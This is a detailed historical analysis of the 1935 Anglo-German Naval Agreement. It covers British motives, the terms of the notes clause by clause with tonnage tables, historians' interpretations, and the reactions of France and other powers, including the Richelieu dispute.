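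Admiral Sir Ernle Chatfield, the professional head of the navy, was less certain than the Naval Staff's advice might suggest. According to Knowledge (XXG), he told the Cabinet that it would be most unwise to oppose the offer. But he was unsure how France would react, and even less sure how the deal would affect Britain's plans for replacing its battleships.

### The other reasons for saying yes

Many ministers feared bombers more than battleships. Hitler's claim in March of air parity had made a strong impression on them, and on 22 May Baldwin admitted that the Air Ministry had misjudged how fast the German air force was growing. Two papers cited by Hall, dated 31 May and 3 June, stressed the urgent need to use diplomacy to reduce Britain's exposure to air attack. The second came two days before the Cabinet met to consider Ribbentrop's demand. The Foreign Office hoped that a naval bargain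 would lead to the air pact that Britain and France had proposed in February.

Hitler later told the Austrian foreign minister that only his claim of air parity had forced Britain into the naval agreement. Eden denied this in his memoirs. Hall doubts the denial and thinks the claim did much to keep Britain from pulling back, since bilateral talks about ships could lead to talks about aircraft. The dates support Hall about the Foreign Office, but they don't support Hitler's version, because the Admiralty was pressing for naval talks in February, before he had made the claim. Britain never got the air pact it hoped for.

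A general election was also approaching, and ministers thought that voters would not forgive them for turning down an offer to limit arms. Historians treat this explanation with some suspicion because politicians later used it to defend themselves. Hall notes that Hoare blamed "larger forces", while critics of appeasement such as A. L. Rowse played down public opinion and held individuals responsible. British newspapers from 1935 suggest that the pressure was real but changed with events. They were hostile to Germany in late April, when the news was about submarines, but by early June they were warmly welcoming the prospect of a deal. Hitler had made his offer in public, which made it politically harder to refuse.

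Almost every British account mentions the fear that Hitler would ask for more. Simon raised it on 5 June, as did the Naval Staff, and Eyres-Monsell told the Cabinet on 19 June that German naval circles might have pushed the figure up if Britain had delayed. Ministers had good grounds for this fear, since Hitler had raised his demands for the army in the same way. Walford Selby, then the British minister in Vienna, summed up the Admiralty's attitude with the proverb about a bird in the hand. Chamberlain was pleased with the result but told his sister that the agreement "looks so good as to make one suspicious".

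Ministers also intended to judge Hitler's intentions towards Britain by Germany's attitude to the agreement. But Germany's fleet was far below the limit and would stay there for years, so Hitler could keep the promise without giving anything up and learn what he could gain from it. Britain could get a clear answer only once Germany was near 35 percent, or if it caught Germany cheating on the size or type of its ships.

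Finally, Britain still wanted a wider settlement. In the note he signed on 18 June, Hoare described the main purpose of the talks as preparing for a general conference on naval limits (NavWeaps, *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs*, 1935). That purpose was real, not just an excuse offered to France, since Japan had said that the Europeans must settle their own limits first.

### Eden and Collier

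In the spring Eden had urged Britain to stand with other League members instead of seeking a general bargain with Germany. In a memorandum of 8 April he proposed using the Stresa meeting to show that Britain was committed to the League's Covenant and determined to carry out its Locarno obligations. Hitler would then face a firm group of powers and could not deal with each separately.

Yet Eden did not apply this argument to the navy. Hall found no objection from him or the Foreign Office's permanent staff to either the naval talks or the agreement. Sir Robert Vansittart, the department's senior official, distrusted German promises and favoured a firmer line, but thought it better for the time being to have something from Germany in writing. Nobody had said what collective action would consist of. MacDonald and Simon had ruled out sanctions at the start of the Stresa conference, and Hoare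 later wrote that preventive war was out of the question. Chatfield recalled that Britain had no practical means of stopping Germany from building ships.

Instead of signing alone, the Cabinet could have told Ribbentrop that Britain would accept 35 percent only as part of a treaty that France and Italy also signed. Ribbentrop set his deadline to rule that out, and ministers chose not to test whether he would keep to it.

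Laurence Collier, head of the Northern Department, made the most pointed criticism inside the Foreign Office. His department was responsible for the Baltic region but had almost no part in preparing the agreement. After Britain signed, Collier pointed to the serious "psychological" damage in the Baltic states. A German fleet of the permitted size would be stronger than any other navy on that sea, including the Soviet one. Craigie had counted German control of the Baltic as a benefit because it would free British ships for other waters, but it left the smaller countries there unable to resist the German navy.

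Collier's own department did not fully agree with him. One of its officials, Paul Gray, thought that Britain had chosen the lesser evil, because Germany was already building warships in breach of the treaty.

### What Hitler wanted

According to Hall, Hitler valued a naval agreement with Britain highly and feared that British rearmament would make one impossible. Hoerber describes the agreement as a failed step towards a lasting alliance between what Hitler regarded as two Aryan races. He connects it with the idea that Britain and Germany had separate spheres of interest, which he also finds in Hitler's speech of 21 May. Britain would keep its empire and its command of the sea, and Germany would be free to act as it wished on the continent.

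The diplomatic gains were more immediate, because Hitler could have them on the day the notes were exchanged, without building any ships. The German guidelines for the talks, which Hoerber quotes, called for equality in all types of ship and, as a result, the end of the naval clauses of Part V. Józef Lipski, the Polish ambassador in Berlin, reported that the Germans saw the agreement as a way out of isolation and a break in the Stresa front. They also believed it closed the argument over their violations of Part V.

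Hitler's long-term intentions are harder to establish. When Germany renounced the agreement in 1939, its government claimed to have made the offer in the "firm conviction" that another war with Britain was excluded for all time, a passage quoted in the British reply (World War II Database's *Memorandum from His Majesty's Government Replying to the German Memorandum* (1939)). Germany had an obvious motive for saying this, since it was blaming Britain for the breach. German History in Documents and Images' *Joachim von Ribbentrop after the Conclusion of the German-British Naval Treaty*, however, says that before the end of June 1935 Hitler had assured Admiral Erich Raeder, the head of the navy, that Germany would eventually bring its fleet to full strength and use it against Britain.

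Hitler may have told each audience what it wanted to hear, or he may have wanted British friendship while he expanded in Europe and expected a conflict later. In either case he needed the agreement in 1935, which suggests that Britain had more bargaining power than it used. If Ribbentrop had carried out his threat to go home, Hitler would have lost an agreement he badly wanted. British ministers could not be sure how much he wanted it, and their own navy was advising them to accept.

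### Was unlimited building the real alternative?

The Cabinet's case for 35 percent depended on comparing it with a German fleet that no treaty limited. But even without a treaty, the supply of shipyards, steel, money and trained men would still have limited the fleet. In June 1935 Germany's only modern capital ships were armoured ships of the *Deutschland* type.

Hoerber's list of German capital ships and their dates suggests that Germany had roughly 126,000 tons by January 1939, including two battleships from before the First World War. This was 24 percent of the 525,000 tons that Hoerber uses for Britain. The *Bismarck*, which he dates to 1940 or 1941, raised the total to about 168,000 tons, still below 35 percent. Germany passed the limit of 183,750 tons only with the *Tirpitz*, which he dates to the same years.

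For at least five years, the limit on capital ships allowed Germany more than it had. That weakens the claim that Britain had to choose in June 1935 between 35 percent and an immediate, unrestrained race. Britain immediately agreed to end the naval clauses in return for a ceiling that would not restrict Germany's largest ships until about 1940.

Historians cannot tell from the record what Germany would have built without the agreement. Hitler might have given the navy more steel and labour, or Raeder might have built only submarines and raiders, which take less time to build than battleships. A fixed ratio was also somewhat useful before Germany reached it, because British planners could base their own programmes on a known maximum. But the urgency on 5 June came from Ribbentrop's deadline and the fear of a higher demand. Germany was not about to overtake the Royal Navy, and Britain could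 have taken several more weeks to consult France and Italy without facing a larger German fleet.

### How historians explain the decision

Donald Cameron Watt wrote the first major study in 1956, when the British government still kept its records closed for fifty years, and he called it an interim judgement. A change in the law in 1967 cut the period to thirty years, which gave Hall access to the Cabinet and Foreign Office files. Hall thinks Watt understood most of the complexity of British motives without them. Hall is more critical of writers who relied mainly on German or other foreign sources and treated the agreement as simply the first act of appeasement.

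In Szudarek's summary, Hall argues that British policymakers wanted to avoid a ruinous arms programme, free the fleet for the Far East, begin a system of European arms control, open the way to an air agreement and reassure the public. Hall's evidence is strongest on how committees and departments handled these aims. Szudarek accepts that Britain had several motives but thinks they are extremely hard to rank. No British ministry opposed the agreement.

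Two later studies start with the navy. Scammell's *The Royal Navy and the strategic origins of the Anglo-German Naval Agreement* (1996) looks for the causes in naval strategy. Maiolo's *The Royal Navy and Nazi Germany, 1933–39* (1998) draws on archival research that the naval historian Jon Tetsuro Sumida praised in a review for leading to a different answer. Szudarek credits both with detailed accounts of the agreement's origins from the Admiralty's point of view. The timing strongly supports this approach, since the Admiralty sought talks before Hitler rejected Part V, and it accepted 35 percent before his speech of 21 May.

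Hoerber uses British Cabinet and Admiralty papers, German diplomatic documents, and memoirs from both countries. He argues that to understand why each side made the agreement, historians should also study how it later changed and why it ended. He sees a consistent British policy of limiting navies by treaty and bringing Germany back as an equal. His sources cover the German side better than Hall's British files do, but explanations from 1938 and 1939 may reflect the quarrels of those years more than the intentions of 1935.

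Historians also disagree about the word "appeasement". Best (1981), in *The Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 1935 and Aspect of Appeasement*, regards the agreement both as part of the long effort at naval arms control and as an important first step in appeasing Nazi Germany. Bushell (2025), in *Beyond Munich*, calls it "proactive" appeasement, a deliberate strategy whose main aim was to uphold the League and collective security while protecting British interests. The British had certainly sought a bargain for years, as Bushell says. The claim about the League is harder to accept, because in February Britain had asked Germany to return to the League in exchange for recognition of its rearmament, but in June it recognised Germany's naval rearmament without asking it to return.

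The Admiralty's strategy best explains why Britain wanted a naval agreement, but not why the Foreign Office, which had thought 35 percent too high in May, gave way within two days in June. The hope of an air pact, the coming election and the fear of a higher demand better explain that decision, and Ribbentrop's deadline left the Foreign Office no time to try for a lower figure.

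## What the agreement allowed, clause by clause

The agreement consists of two short notes. The delegations exchanged drafts on 15 June 1935. On 18 June Hoare wrote to Ribbentrop accepting the German proposal and setting out how it would work, and Ribbentrop replied the same day, confirming that Hoare had described it correctly. UK Parliament's *Exchange of Notes* (1935), the official treaty record, lists Germany and the United Kingdom as the only parties. The notes did not provide for ratification, and both governments regarded the agreement as "permanent and definite" from the day they signed.

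Hoare's note centres on seven explanations, lettered (a) to (g) in the Foreign Office's *Exchange of notes between the United Kingdom and Germany* (1935). Unlike the British plan of January 1935, they set only a proportion and give no figure in tons.

### The ratio and what could change it

Under explanation (a), the total tonnage of the German fleet was never to exceed 35 percent of the combined tonnage of the British Commonwealth's navies. The two governments would calculate the 35 percent from the Commonwealth's treaty limits or, if those lapsed, from its actual tonnage. The Washington and London treaties both expired at the end of 1936, so the treaty limits would apply for only eighteen months unless the powers agreed on new ones.

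Britain counted the Commonwealth's navies as one fleet, as it had in 1922 and 1930. Szudarek notes that the Irish Free State objected because it thought this weakened the constitutional position of the dominions. Counting the navies together also meant that a new Australian cruiser could raise the German ceiling, although Australia had not signed the notes.

The notes had no end date and no procedure for withdrawal, whereas a party to the Washington treaty could withdraw on two years' notice. After Germany renounced the agreement in 1939, the British government argued in a memorandum, reproduced by World War II Database, that only the two governments together could have ended or changed it. Britain had an interest in reading the notes that way, but nothing in them supports a right to withdraw unilaterally.

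Under explanation (c), Germany would keep to the ratio "in all circumstances", so it could not claim a larger share if France or the Soviet Union built more ships. This was a real concession, because the parties to the London treaty could exceed their own limits in response to shipbuilding by a country outside it. Eyres-Monsell told the Commons on 21 June that Germany's promise should make things easier for the other naval powers (Hansard (1935)).

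The same explanation qualified the promise. If "abnormal and exceptional construction by other Powers" violently upset the general balance of naval strength, Germany gained only the right to invite Britain to examine the new situation. The notes did not define "abnormal" or specify who would decide whether the condition had been met. In paragraph 3 of his note, Hoare accepted the reservation on the understanding that the 35:100 ratio would stand unless both governments agreed to change it.

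The Labour MP George Hall overstated the clause when he told the Commons on 22 July that it provided for a German increase after abnormal building (Hansard, *Admiralty Office*). Frederick Cocks, another Labour member, made a better objection in the same debate, that Britain could let Germany go above 35 percent without consulting any other country. France would have no say even if its own shipbuilding had prompted the German request.

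Explanation (b) dealt with a future general treaty. Britain no longer expected that treaty to use ratios, because some countries found it wounding to accept permanent naval inferiority. Eyres-Monsell told the Commons that Britain was instead asking each power what fleet it meant to have in 1942. Germany agreed not to insist on writing its ratio into the treaty, provided it received "full guarantees that this ratio can be maintained". Any general treaty would therefore have to leave Germany room to build up to 35 percent, which made the figure an entitlement as well as a limit.

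### The tonnage in each category

Explanation (d) applied the 35 percent limit to each category of warship as well as to the total, as Simon had asked on 6 June. Germany's share in the table is 35 percent of the Washington treaty's ceilings for capital ships and carriers and of the London treaty's limits for the other categories, ignoring for now the special rule for submarines.

| Category | Commonwealth allowance (tons) | German share at 35 percent (tons) | Versailles limit (tons) |
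|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 525,000 | 183,750 | 60,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 47,250 | 0 |
| Heavy cruisers | 146,800 | 51,380 | 0 |
| Light cruisers | 192,200 | 67,270 | 36,000 |
| Destroyers (and torpedo boats) | 150,000 | 52,500 | 12,000 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 18,445 | 0 |
| Total | 1,201,700 | 420,595 | 108,000 |

The figures Eyres-Monsell gave the Commons on 26 June (Hansard) match the table except for capital ships. He put Germany's share at 118,650 tons of cruisers, the sum of the two cruiser rows, and 52,500 tons of destroyers. His submarine figure of 23,715 tons is 45 percent of 52,700, and his overall total implies 135,000 tons of British carriers, as in the table.

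For capital ships he gave 166,163 tons, based on the roughly 474,750 tons that Britain would have at the end of 1936, after the London treaty's cuts. Using the Washington ceiling of 525,000 tons would have given 183,750. On his basis, Germany's total came to 403,008 tons. German officials preferred the higher figure for capital ships. According to Papers Past's *German Fleet*, a writer giving the official view in the *Beobachter* claimed 183,750 tons of battleships two days after the signing. The difference of about 17,600 tons was roughly half the tonnage of the largest battleship the Washington treaty allowed.

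On either figure, Germany could have nearly four times the 108,000 tons that Versailles had allowed. Its capital ship tonnage could roughly triple.

At their declared weight, the *Deutschland* and its two sister ships used up 30,000 tons of the capital ship category. Cocks calculated that Germany could add five battleships of 26,000 tons each, the size of the two it had already begun. That would bring the total to 160,000 tons, just under Eyres-Monsell's figure.

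The limits on categories of ship were looser than the limit on total tonnage, and Germany accepted them only "in principle". A future general treaty could let Germany exceed 35 percent in one category if it made an equal cut in another. Without such a treaty, the British and German governments would settle any variation between themselves. Under explanation (e), Germany could also treat cruisers and destroyers as a single category for as long as other important naval powers did so, which would give it 171,150 tons to divide between them as it liked. These exceptions gave Germany some room to depart from the balanced fleet that Britain wanted.

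Still, the category limits had some effect. In its 1939 memorandum, the British government said that Germany's quota had in practice kept it from building more than five cruisers with 8-inch guns. That fits the table, since 51,380 tons is enough for five 10,000-ton ships but not six.

Explanation (g) dealt with leftover tonnage. Because a quota seldom divides evenly into whole ships, the two governments would agree on adjustments that let Germany use its full tonnage, provided the total did not depart substantially or permanently from the ratio. The leftovers could be large. After three armoured ships and five 26,000-ton battleships, the German figure of 183,750 tons would leave 23,750 tons, 2,250 short of another battleship.

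### The submarine clause

Explanation (f) gave Germany the right to as much submarine tonnage as the whole Commonwealth possessed. The German government promised not to exceed 45 percent of that tonnage unless a situation arose that "in their opinion" made more submarines necessary. It would then have to notify Britain and hold a "friendly discussion" before going higher. Germany started this procedure in December 1938.

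John Wilmot, a Labour MP, asked in July 1935 whether Germany could build without limit in such a case and whether it would be the only judge of the circumstances. Eyres-Monsell answered no, saying that equality was the limit and Germany had to give warning (Hansard (1935)). He was right about the limit, but the clause's wording does not support him on who would judge, since Germany's own opinion was enough to start the procedure. Britain could ask for a discussion first but could not refuse, although it could refuse a German request to reopen the ratio itself.

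Eyres-Monsell defended submarine parity to the Cabinet on 19 June by pointing out that the London treaty gave its parties equal submarine tonnage. The main safeguard was the limit on Germany's total tonnage, which meant that Germany had to give up other ships to have extra submarines.

| Submarines as a share of the Commonwealth's | German submarines (tons) | Tonnage left for other German ships | Other ships given up (tons) |
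|---|---|---|---|
| 35 percent | 18,445 | 402,150 | 0 |
| 45 percent | 23,715 | 396,880 | 5,270 |
| 100 percent | 52,700 | 367,895 | 34,255 |

At parity in submarines, Germany would have to give up about 34,300 tons of other ships, and the rest of its fleet would fall from 35 to 32 percent of the Commonwealth's. The exchange was even in tonnage, but submarines and battleships did very different damage per ton. Those 34,300 tons could make one battleship close to the Washington treaty's size limit, or 68 submarines of 500 tons. The clause did not limit the number of submarines, so even at 45 percent Germany could have 47 of 500 tons or 94 of 250 tons. According to Cocks, it was already building both sizes.

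David Lloyd George, who had been prime minister when German submarines were sinking British merchant ships in 1917, told the Commons that the submarines had brought the country within a few weeks of starvation. He argued that Britain should have tried again to abolish submarines before agreeing that Germany could have more. Eyres-Monsell replied that abolition was a matter for the general conference, but that the German delegation supported it and was prepared to scrap its submarines if the other powers agreed, a promise that does not appear in the notes.

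Winston Churchill, then a Conservative backbencher, thought Germany could safely make the offer because he expected France, Italy and Japan to refuse. He also questioned why Germany wanted so many submarines. Admiral Beatty, a former head of the navy, had recently said that a properly protected battle fleet was now practically safe from them. Churchill reasoned that, if this was true, submarines could only be used effectively against merchant shipping.

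### A ceiling that rose with the British fleet

Because the notes fixed a ratio, Germany could build another 35 tons for every 100 that Britain added. George Hall said that the Admiralty wanted 70 cruisers instead of the 50 on which the London treaty was based. Those 20 extra cruisers would entitle Germany to seven more of the same average size.

Britain could replace an old ship with a new one of the same weight without raising the German ceiling. This mattered because only three of its capital ships would be under the age limit by the end of 1936. But old and new ships counted alike under the notes, so once the treaty limits lapsed, each old battleship Britain kept in service would let Germany build 35 percent of its weight in new ships. Vice-Admiral Gordon Campbell, who thought the agreement probably the best Britain could get, complained that it gave Germany "a brand new navy" while much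 of Britain's was close to obsolete.

For every 100 tons Britain built, its lead over Germany would also grow by 65 tons. Other countries got no such compensation for facing more German ships. *Britain Veers Toward Germany*, an article in the American magazine The New Republic, called the percentage the "master stroke" of German diplomacy and argued that it gave Germany a stake in British sea power. That stake was small while the German fleet was still far below the limit.

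Eyres-Monsell told the Commons that the German submarine limit would fall if Britain reduced its own submarine tonnage. Cocks objected that Germany had claimed a minimum requirement for submarines and would not necessarily follow a British cut. The notes contain no such minimum, so Eyres-Monsell was right about the terms as written.

### What the notes left out

The agreement gave Britain no right to inspect German shipyards and did not require Germany to report what it was building. The Washington treaty did not provide for inspectors either, but it required its parties to notify one another of new capital ships and carriers. The British and German delegations exchanged building programmes during their talks, but the notes did not oblige them to continue. When the German Government renounced the agreement in 1939, it said the obligation to exchange information came from a second naval agreement,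 signed in 1937.

The notes gave Britain no new way to detect secret German shipbuilding. Cocks wanted supervision because Germany had already built submarines in secret. Colonel John Gretton, a Conservative MP, said Britain had only Germany's word for limits it could not accurately check. Churchill was astonished to learn that Germany had begun two 26,000-ton battleships in 1934 without the Admiralty's knowledge.

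The notes also set no penalty for building too much. Britain could protest, but Gretton expected any accusation to cause a diplomatic quarrel. Britain could build more ships, but that would raise the German ceiling and make part of the excess legal.

Germany also remained free to choose the size and guns of individual ships, since it was still outside the Washington treaty. George Hall regretted that Britain had not used the talks to seek smaller battleships and cruisers. Eyres-Monsell said that the delegations had discussed such limits but could put them forward only at a conference with the other powers.

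The agreement set no timetable either. Britain could not begin replacing its capital ships until January 1937, and Cocks asked whether it had requested that Germany wait until then. Eyres-Monsell said only that the British representatives had done their best to persuade Germany to build at a moderate rate. Churchill estimated that four annual programmes like the current one would bring Germany close to 35 percent of the existing British fleet by 1939 or 1940. He overestimated how quickly Germany would build its largest ships, but the notes did not rule out that pace.

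The notes also dropped the political terms of the February statement, so Germany did not have to return to the League of Nations or join a security pact. Cocks pointed out that the statement called for the new arms limits and the general settlement to take effect "simultaneously". He argued that giving Germany the part it wanted left the other powers with less leverage to get what they wanted.

Eyres-Monsell answered that navies had long had their own treaties and need not wait for agreement on armies and aircraft. He also quoted the president of the French Senate's foreign affairs committee, who saw nothing in the February statement to stop Britain from making a preliminary agreement with Germany. That may rebut the charge that Britain had broken its word, but it does not address Cocks's point about bargaining power.

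The notes do not mention the Treaty of Versailles. When George Hall asked on 21 June whether the agreement contravened it, Eyres-Monsell called this a legal point and asked for notice of the question, though according to Szudarek he considered the issue purely academic. In Szudarek's view, Britain had legalised Hitler's repudiation of Part V. But Britain could consent only for itself, and the other signatories had not released Germany from the naval clauses. France had asked for further discussion in a note that reached London on the morning of 18 June, a few hours before Britain signed.

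## How other powers responded, June 1935 to March 1936

Britain told the French and Italian governments about the 1935 agreement eleven days before signing it, contrary to a common account that it signed without their knowledge. But Simon had accepted the 35 percent ratio the day before Britain notified them, so the other naval powers could comment on the bargain but had little chance of changing it. The historian Charles Bloch treated the agreement as a double-cross of the French.

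### The notice of 7 June

In the note, marked "secret", the Foreign Office listed four points of the German offer and added that the British government had already concluded that it should accept. Because the matter was urgent, Britain wanted any observations within a few days. Craigie told the American embassy that he hoped to have them before the delegations met again at the end of the following week.

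Bingham, the American ambassador, told Washington that, as he understood it, the British had informally accepted Germany's offer whatever the continental naval powers might think, and were delaying the formal reply for tactical reasons. They had also decided not to raise the Treaty of Versailles with the Germans, who already had ships that it did not allow, but they expected that the French and Italians might raise it.

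The notice also left out the special allowance for submarines and Germany's right to ask Britain for a review if another country built warships on an exceptional scale. Both terms mattered to France, which was an obvious candidate to set off such a review.

The French reply reached the British embassy in Paris on 17 June and the Foreign Office on 18 June, the day of the signing. France was partly to blame for the delay, because Pierre Laval had taken office on 7 June as its third prime minister in little more than a week. But Britain still had time to read the reply before signing, and on 10 July Frederick Cocks, a Labour critic of the agreement, asked in the Commons why it had not. Eden answered that Britain had given the French government the outline of the agreement (Hansard, 1935).

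Another member asked whether the German delegation had set a time limit for signing, and Eden said it had not. Ribbentrop's deadline of 4 June had applied to the ratio, and Britain had already met it. Hoare could therefore have spent another week on the French objections without missing a German deadline. Chamberlain, however, wrote to his sister on 22 June that the annoyance of the French did not surprise him, "but there was no time to be lost" (quoted in Szudarek).

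The French had earlier reasons to feel misled. On 23 March Eden had assured Laval, then foreign minister, that the British visit to Berlin would be purely exploratory. In early April the British ambassadors in Paris and Rome suggested putting off naval talks with Germany until after the Stresa conference. Craigie and Eyres-Monsell dismissed the idea and thought Britain could ignore the French and Italian position.

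### Replies from the naval powers

The United States and Japan had the least to fear from a German fleet, and neither objected. Bingham regarded the accord as constructive. He suggested that Washington let him make a general favourable statement, which he had reason to believe the Foreign Office would welcome. Szudarek describes the American response as positive.

Japan did not object to the agreement, provided that it left Japan's own position and proposals untouched, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Naval Plans* (1935), which cited a dispatch from the Tokyo correspondent of *The Times*. Japan also wanted the next naval conference limited to the five Washington powers and saw no need to include Germany. In May it had demanded that the European powers first agree on limits among themselves. Britain had met part of that demand, but this did not commit Japan to accept any limit of its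 own.

Italy reserved its opinion and offered to discuss the German claim later. According to the same newspaper, the Italian government was still trying in mid-June to improve security in Central Europe and reduce friction among the Danube states. Both aims were part of the programme that Britain and France had proposed in February. After the signing, the Italian government became more critical.

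Only France rejected the proposal outright. *The Times* understood that the French reply was stiffer than the British had expected. France argued that Britain had no authority to accept a percentage that conflicted with the peace treaty, and said it now considered itself free of the naval ratios it had accepted.

### The Baltic

Britain did not send the notice of 7 June to the countries on the Baltic, where the German fleet would dominate. The Soviet Union protested sharply. Its ambassador in London took the complaint to the Northern Department, whose head, Laurence Collier, had his own doubts about the agreement.

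The smaller countries disagreed about the agreement. Szudarek found the greatest alarm in Denmark and Sweden and less in Norway. The Finns welcomed it because they saw the German fleet as a guarantee of their independence, won from Russia in 1917. A country's view evidently depended on whether it feared Germany or the Soviet Union more.

Poland took the news calmly. Polish officials attributed Britain's decision to the Franco-Soviet pact, the coming British election and a wish to settle a matter of direct British interest despite any legal objections. They also concluded that Poland would need stronger forces to stay on good terms with Germany. Arthur Aveling, a British diplomat in Warsaw, told them that Britain had signed at the last possible moment, because the German terms would have been much harder a year later.

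The Dutch minister in Berlin, Johan Paul van Limburg Stirum, thought the agreement might have dangerous consequences, but he approved of it as a way to isolate the Soviet Union. He told the American ambassador there that Germany would control the Baltic while Turkey blocked the way to the Mediterranean and Japan watched the Pacific coast. The British files that Szudarek uses contain no evidence that British ministers intended this. But the Soviet government already suspected Britain of turning Germany eastwards, and could easily have read the agreement the same way.

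### One ratio, two fleets

Some in the British government said the agreement was good for France too. Eyres-Monsell told the Cabinet on 19 June that it favoured the French as much as the British. Ralph Wigram, head of the Foreign Office's Central Department, wrote to Churchill on the day of the signing that the French would not be sorry in the end that Britain had settled the matter for them.

The case for this rested on total tonnage. Craigie told the Americans that the ratio would leave France with a fleet an estimated 30 percent stronger than Germany's, counting only ships below the age limit. François Pietri, the French navy minister, said his fleet was 54 percent of the British, including ships under construction, according to The Press' *Bigger French Fleet* (1935). On that count, France would have about 50 percent more tonnage than a German fleet at its limit.

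The situation was much worse in capital ships. The table uses the Washington treaty ceilings and, for Germany, 35 percent of the British ceiling.

| Capital ships | Tons | Share of the British ceiling (525,000 tons) | Share of the French ceiling (175,000 tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany at 35 percent | 183,750 | 35 percent | 105 percent |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33 percent | 100 percent |
| Germany and Italy together | 358,750 | 68 percent | 205 percent |

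Germany could have 8,750 tons more than France. On Eyres-Monsell's smaller figure for the German share, 166,163 tons, it would have about 8,800 tons less. Which country came out ahead therefore depended on which of the disputed figures was right, but they were close to equal on either one.

Germany's near-equality with France in capital ships was dangerous for France because it also had to guard against Italy. Britain could face the German and Italian capital ships together with almost a third of its own tonnage to spare. If France kept half its capital ships in the Mediterranean to match half of Italy's, it would have 87,500 tons left for the Atlantic and the Channel, less than half of what Germany could have there. France therefore needed Italy's friendship more as the German navy grew. Pietri said on 25 June that better relations with Italy allowed France to move some of its Mediterranean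 ships to its northern fleets.

Germany's tonnage limit rose with the size of the British fleet, so if Britain built a 35,000-ton battleship with Japan in mind, Germany could build another 12,250 tons that France might have to face. The Washington Treaty would limit France's own fleet until the end of 1936, and after that France would have to pay for any ships it built in response.

Britain compared the agreement with unlimited German building, while France compared it with the fleet Germany was allowed under Versailles. That fleet's 60,000 tons of armoured ships came to about a third of the French ceiling. Britain had the more realistic view of what Germany would do, since nobody was going to enforce the Versailles limit. But France had grounds to complain, because Britain was giving up a legal limit that protected France far more than it protected Britain.

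### The Versailles objection

France argued that no single victor could release Germany from the Treaty of Versailles, which was an agreement between Germany and all the victors. Britain had accepted much the same rule in its joint statement with France in February, but in June it consented to part of Germany's rearmament without the other victors.

That argument was strong, but the conclusion the French drew from it was weaker. The Press reported that on 25 June the naval committee of the Chamber of Deputies unanimously declared that the agreement had annulled the Treaty of Versailles and so restored France's complete freedom to build warships. But if Britain had no power to change the treaty, the agreement could not have annulled it. France's own limits came from the Washington treaty, which Germany had never signed. France owed those obligations to Britain, the United States, Japan and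 Italy, and it could ask them for a conference but could not just stop observing the limits.

The French had a better argument from fairness. They had accepted a limit of 175,000 tons of capital ships in 1922, when Germany could have only old battleships and 10,000-ton replacements. That limit was less tolerable once Germany was allowed as many capital ships as France. The British government had used similar reasoning to defend its own decision, arguing that Versailles no longer matched the facts.

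Early in July Hoare asked Craigie to write a memorandum answering the French government's political and legal criticisms. Foreign Office officials disagreed about its contents. The final version, dated 17 July, went to Sir George Clerk, the ambassador in Paris, who advised on 25 July against handing it over because it would only cause new friction. Eyres-Monsell had avoided the legal question in the Commons, and other public defenders of the agreement relied on expediency. The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1935) described French hesitations as understandable but welcomed the agreement wholeheartedly, arguing that each German offer the powers had refused had led to a higher demand.

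Eden went to Paris on 21 June to repair the damage. According to the press report *France Agrees*, Laval said afterwards that they had agreed their countries needed to collaborate closely. In a gloomier telegram to London, Eden wrote that the French saw the agreement as a blow to the February statement and that no British argument would change their minds. Laval himself was not inclined to dwell on what had happened, but he was determined to preserve what was left.

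The separate naval deal made it harder for Britain to reach the air pact it still wanted with Germany. After 18 June, as Szudarek shows, the French insisted that the powers negotiate the air pact alongside a limit on armies and the eastern and Danube pacts. They had good reason to, because Britain had just taken the part of the package it wanted and left the rest. Britain accepted the link, but Germany would not join the other pacts, so the air pact never came about.

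### The *Richelieu*

On 22 October 1935 the dockyard at Brest laid the keel of the *Richelieu*, a battleship planned at 35,000 tons with eight 15-inch guns. According to the usual account, which rests on the work of naval historians John Jordan and Robert Dumas, the ship took France over its Washington treaty allowance. When Britain objected, the French answered that Britain had already set aside the disarmament clauses of Versailles by making its own bargain with Germany. If this account is right, it is the most direct evidence that the agreement made another country less restrained.

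But France had decided to build the ship before the agreement existed, and its immediate rival was Italy. France had designed two smaller battleships, the *Dunkerque* and the *Strasbourg*, to catch Germany's *Deutschland* class, which was built under the Versailles limits. Italy responded in 1934 with two *Littorio*-class ships, each with nine 15-inch guns. That July the French naval command asked for a design to match the Italian ships, and by the end of November it had six proposals. On 12 March 1935 the government already had one 35,000-ton ship in that year's programme and proposed another to follow after 1 January 1937, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *French Forces* (1935).

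It is also doubtful that the *Richelieu* broke the Washington treaty. The charge depends on a limit of 70,000 tons for new French capital ships before 1937. The *Dunkerque* and *Strasbourg* had used about 53,000 tons of it, so the *Richelieu* raised the total to 88,000, which was 18,000 over the limit. Eyres-Monsell rejected this reading in the Commons on 19 March 1935, three months before the agreement. He said that the Washington treaty let France lay down 175,000 tons in replacement ships and use its allotment as it saw fit, provided that no ship exceeded 35,000 tons (Hansard, 1935). He said France would therefore be within its rights to start a ship of that size that year, and Britain would not protest.

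The two readings differ over the London treaty of 1930, which kept France to those 70,000 tons until the end of 1936. France signed the treaty but never ratified it, and Eyres-Monsell concluded that the question of a breach did not arise. His view carries some weight because Britain wanted smaller battleships, yet he conceded that it had no legal case against a French one of the largest size.

This makes the reported British objection in the autumn puzzling, since Britain's own minister had called the same thing lawful in March. Britain may have objected on political grounds, to discourage large battleships before the next naval conference. In any case, France could point to the agreement in reply, and Britain could hardly criticize it for disloyalty to naval treaties. France still slowed work on the *Richelieu* to ease British concerns, although shipyard strikes also caused delays.

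The agreement may have had more effect on other parts of the French programme. A week after it was signed, the French government planned to ask parliament for £2.7 million for naval construction, but the battleship in that request was the one it had authorised earlier in the year. In March 1935 the government had planned to start its second ship after 1 January 1937, when the treaty limits would have lapsed. The navy ordered that ship, the *Jean Bart*, together with the *Richelieu* in August and laid it down in December 1936. The agreement may explain the change of date, which was only a few weeks.

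France planned two more battleships after Germany ordered the *Bismarck* and *Tirpitz*. This decision is more closely linked to the agreement, because Britain had accepted German capital ships of that size within the 35 percent limit. Germany might have built them anyway, but France could no longer ask Britain to join in calling them illegal.

### What ended the Stresa Front

Szudarek writes that the agreement broke the common front of Britain, France and Italy towards Germany, and the German government hoped it had. He is right about one part of the front, because on 18 June Britain gave up the position that German rearmament needed a general settlement, at least for naval arms. It is less clear whether the agreement also ended the three countries' willingness to act together against Germany.

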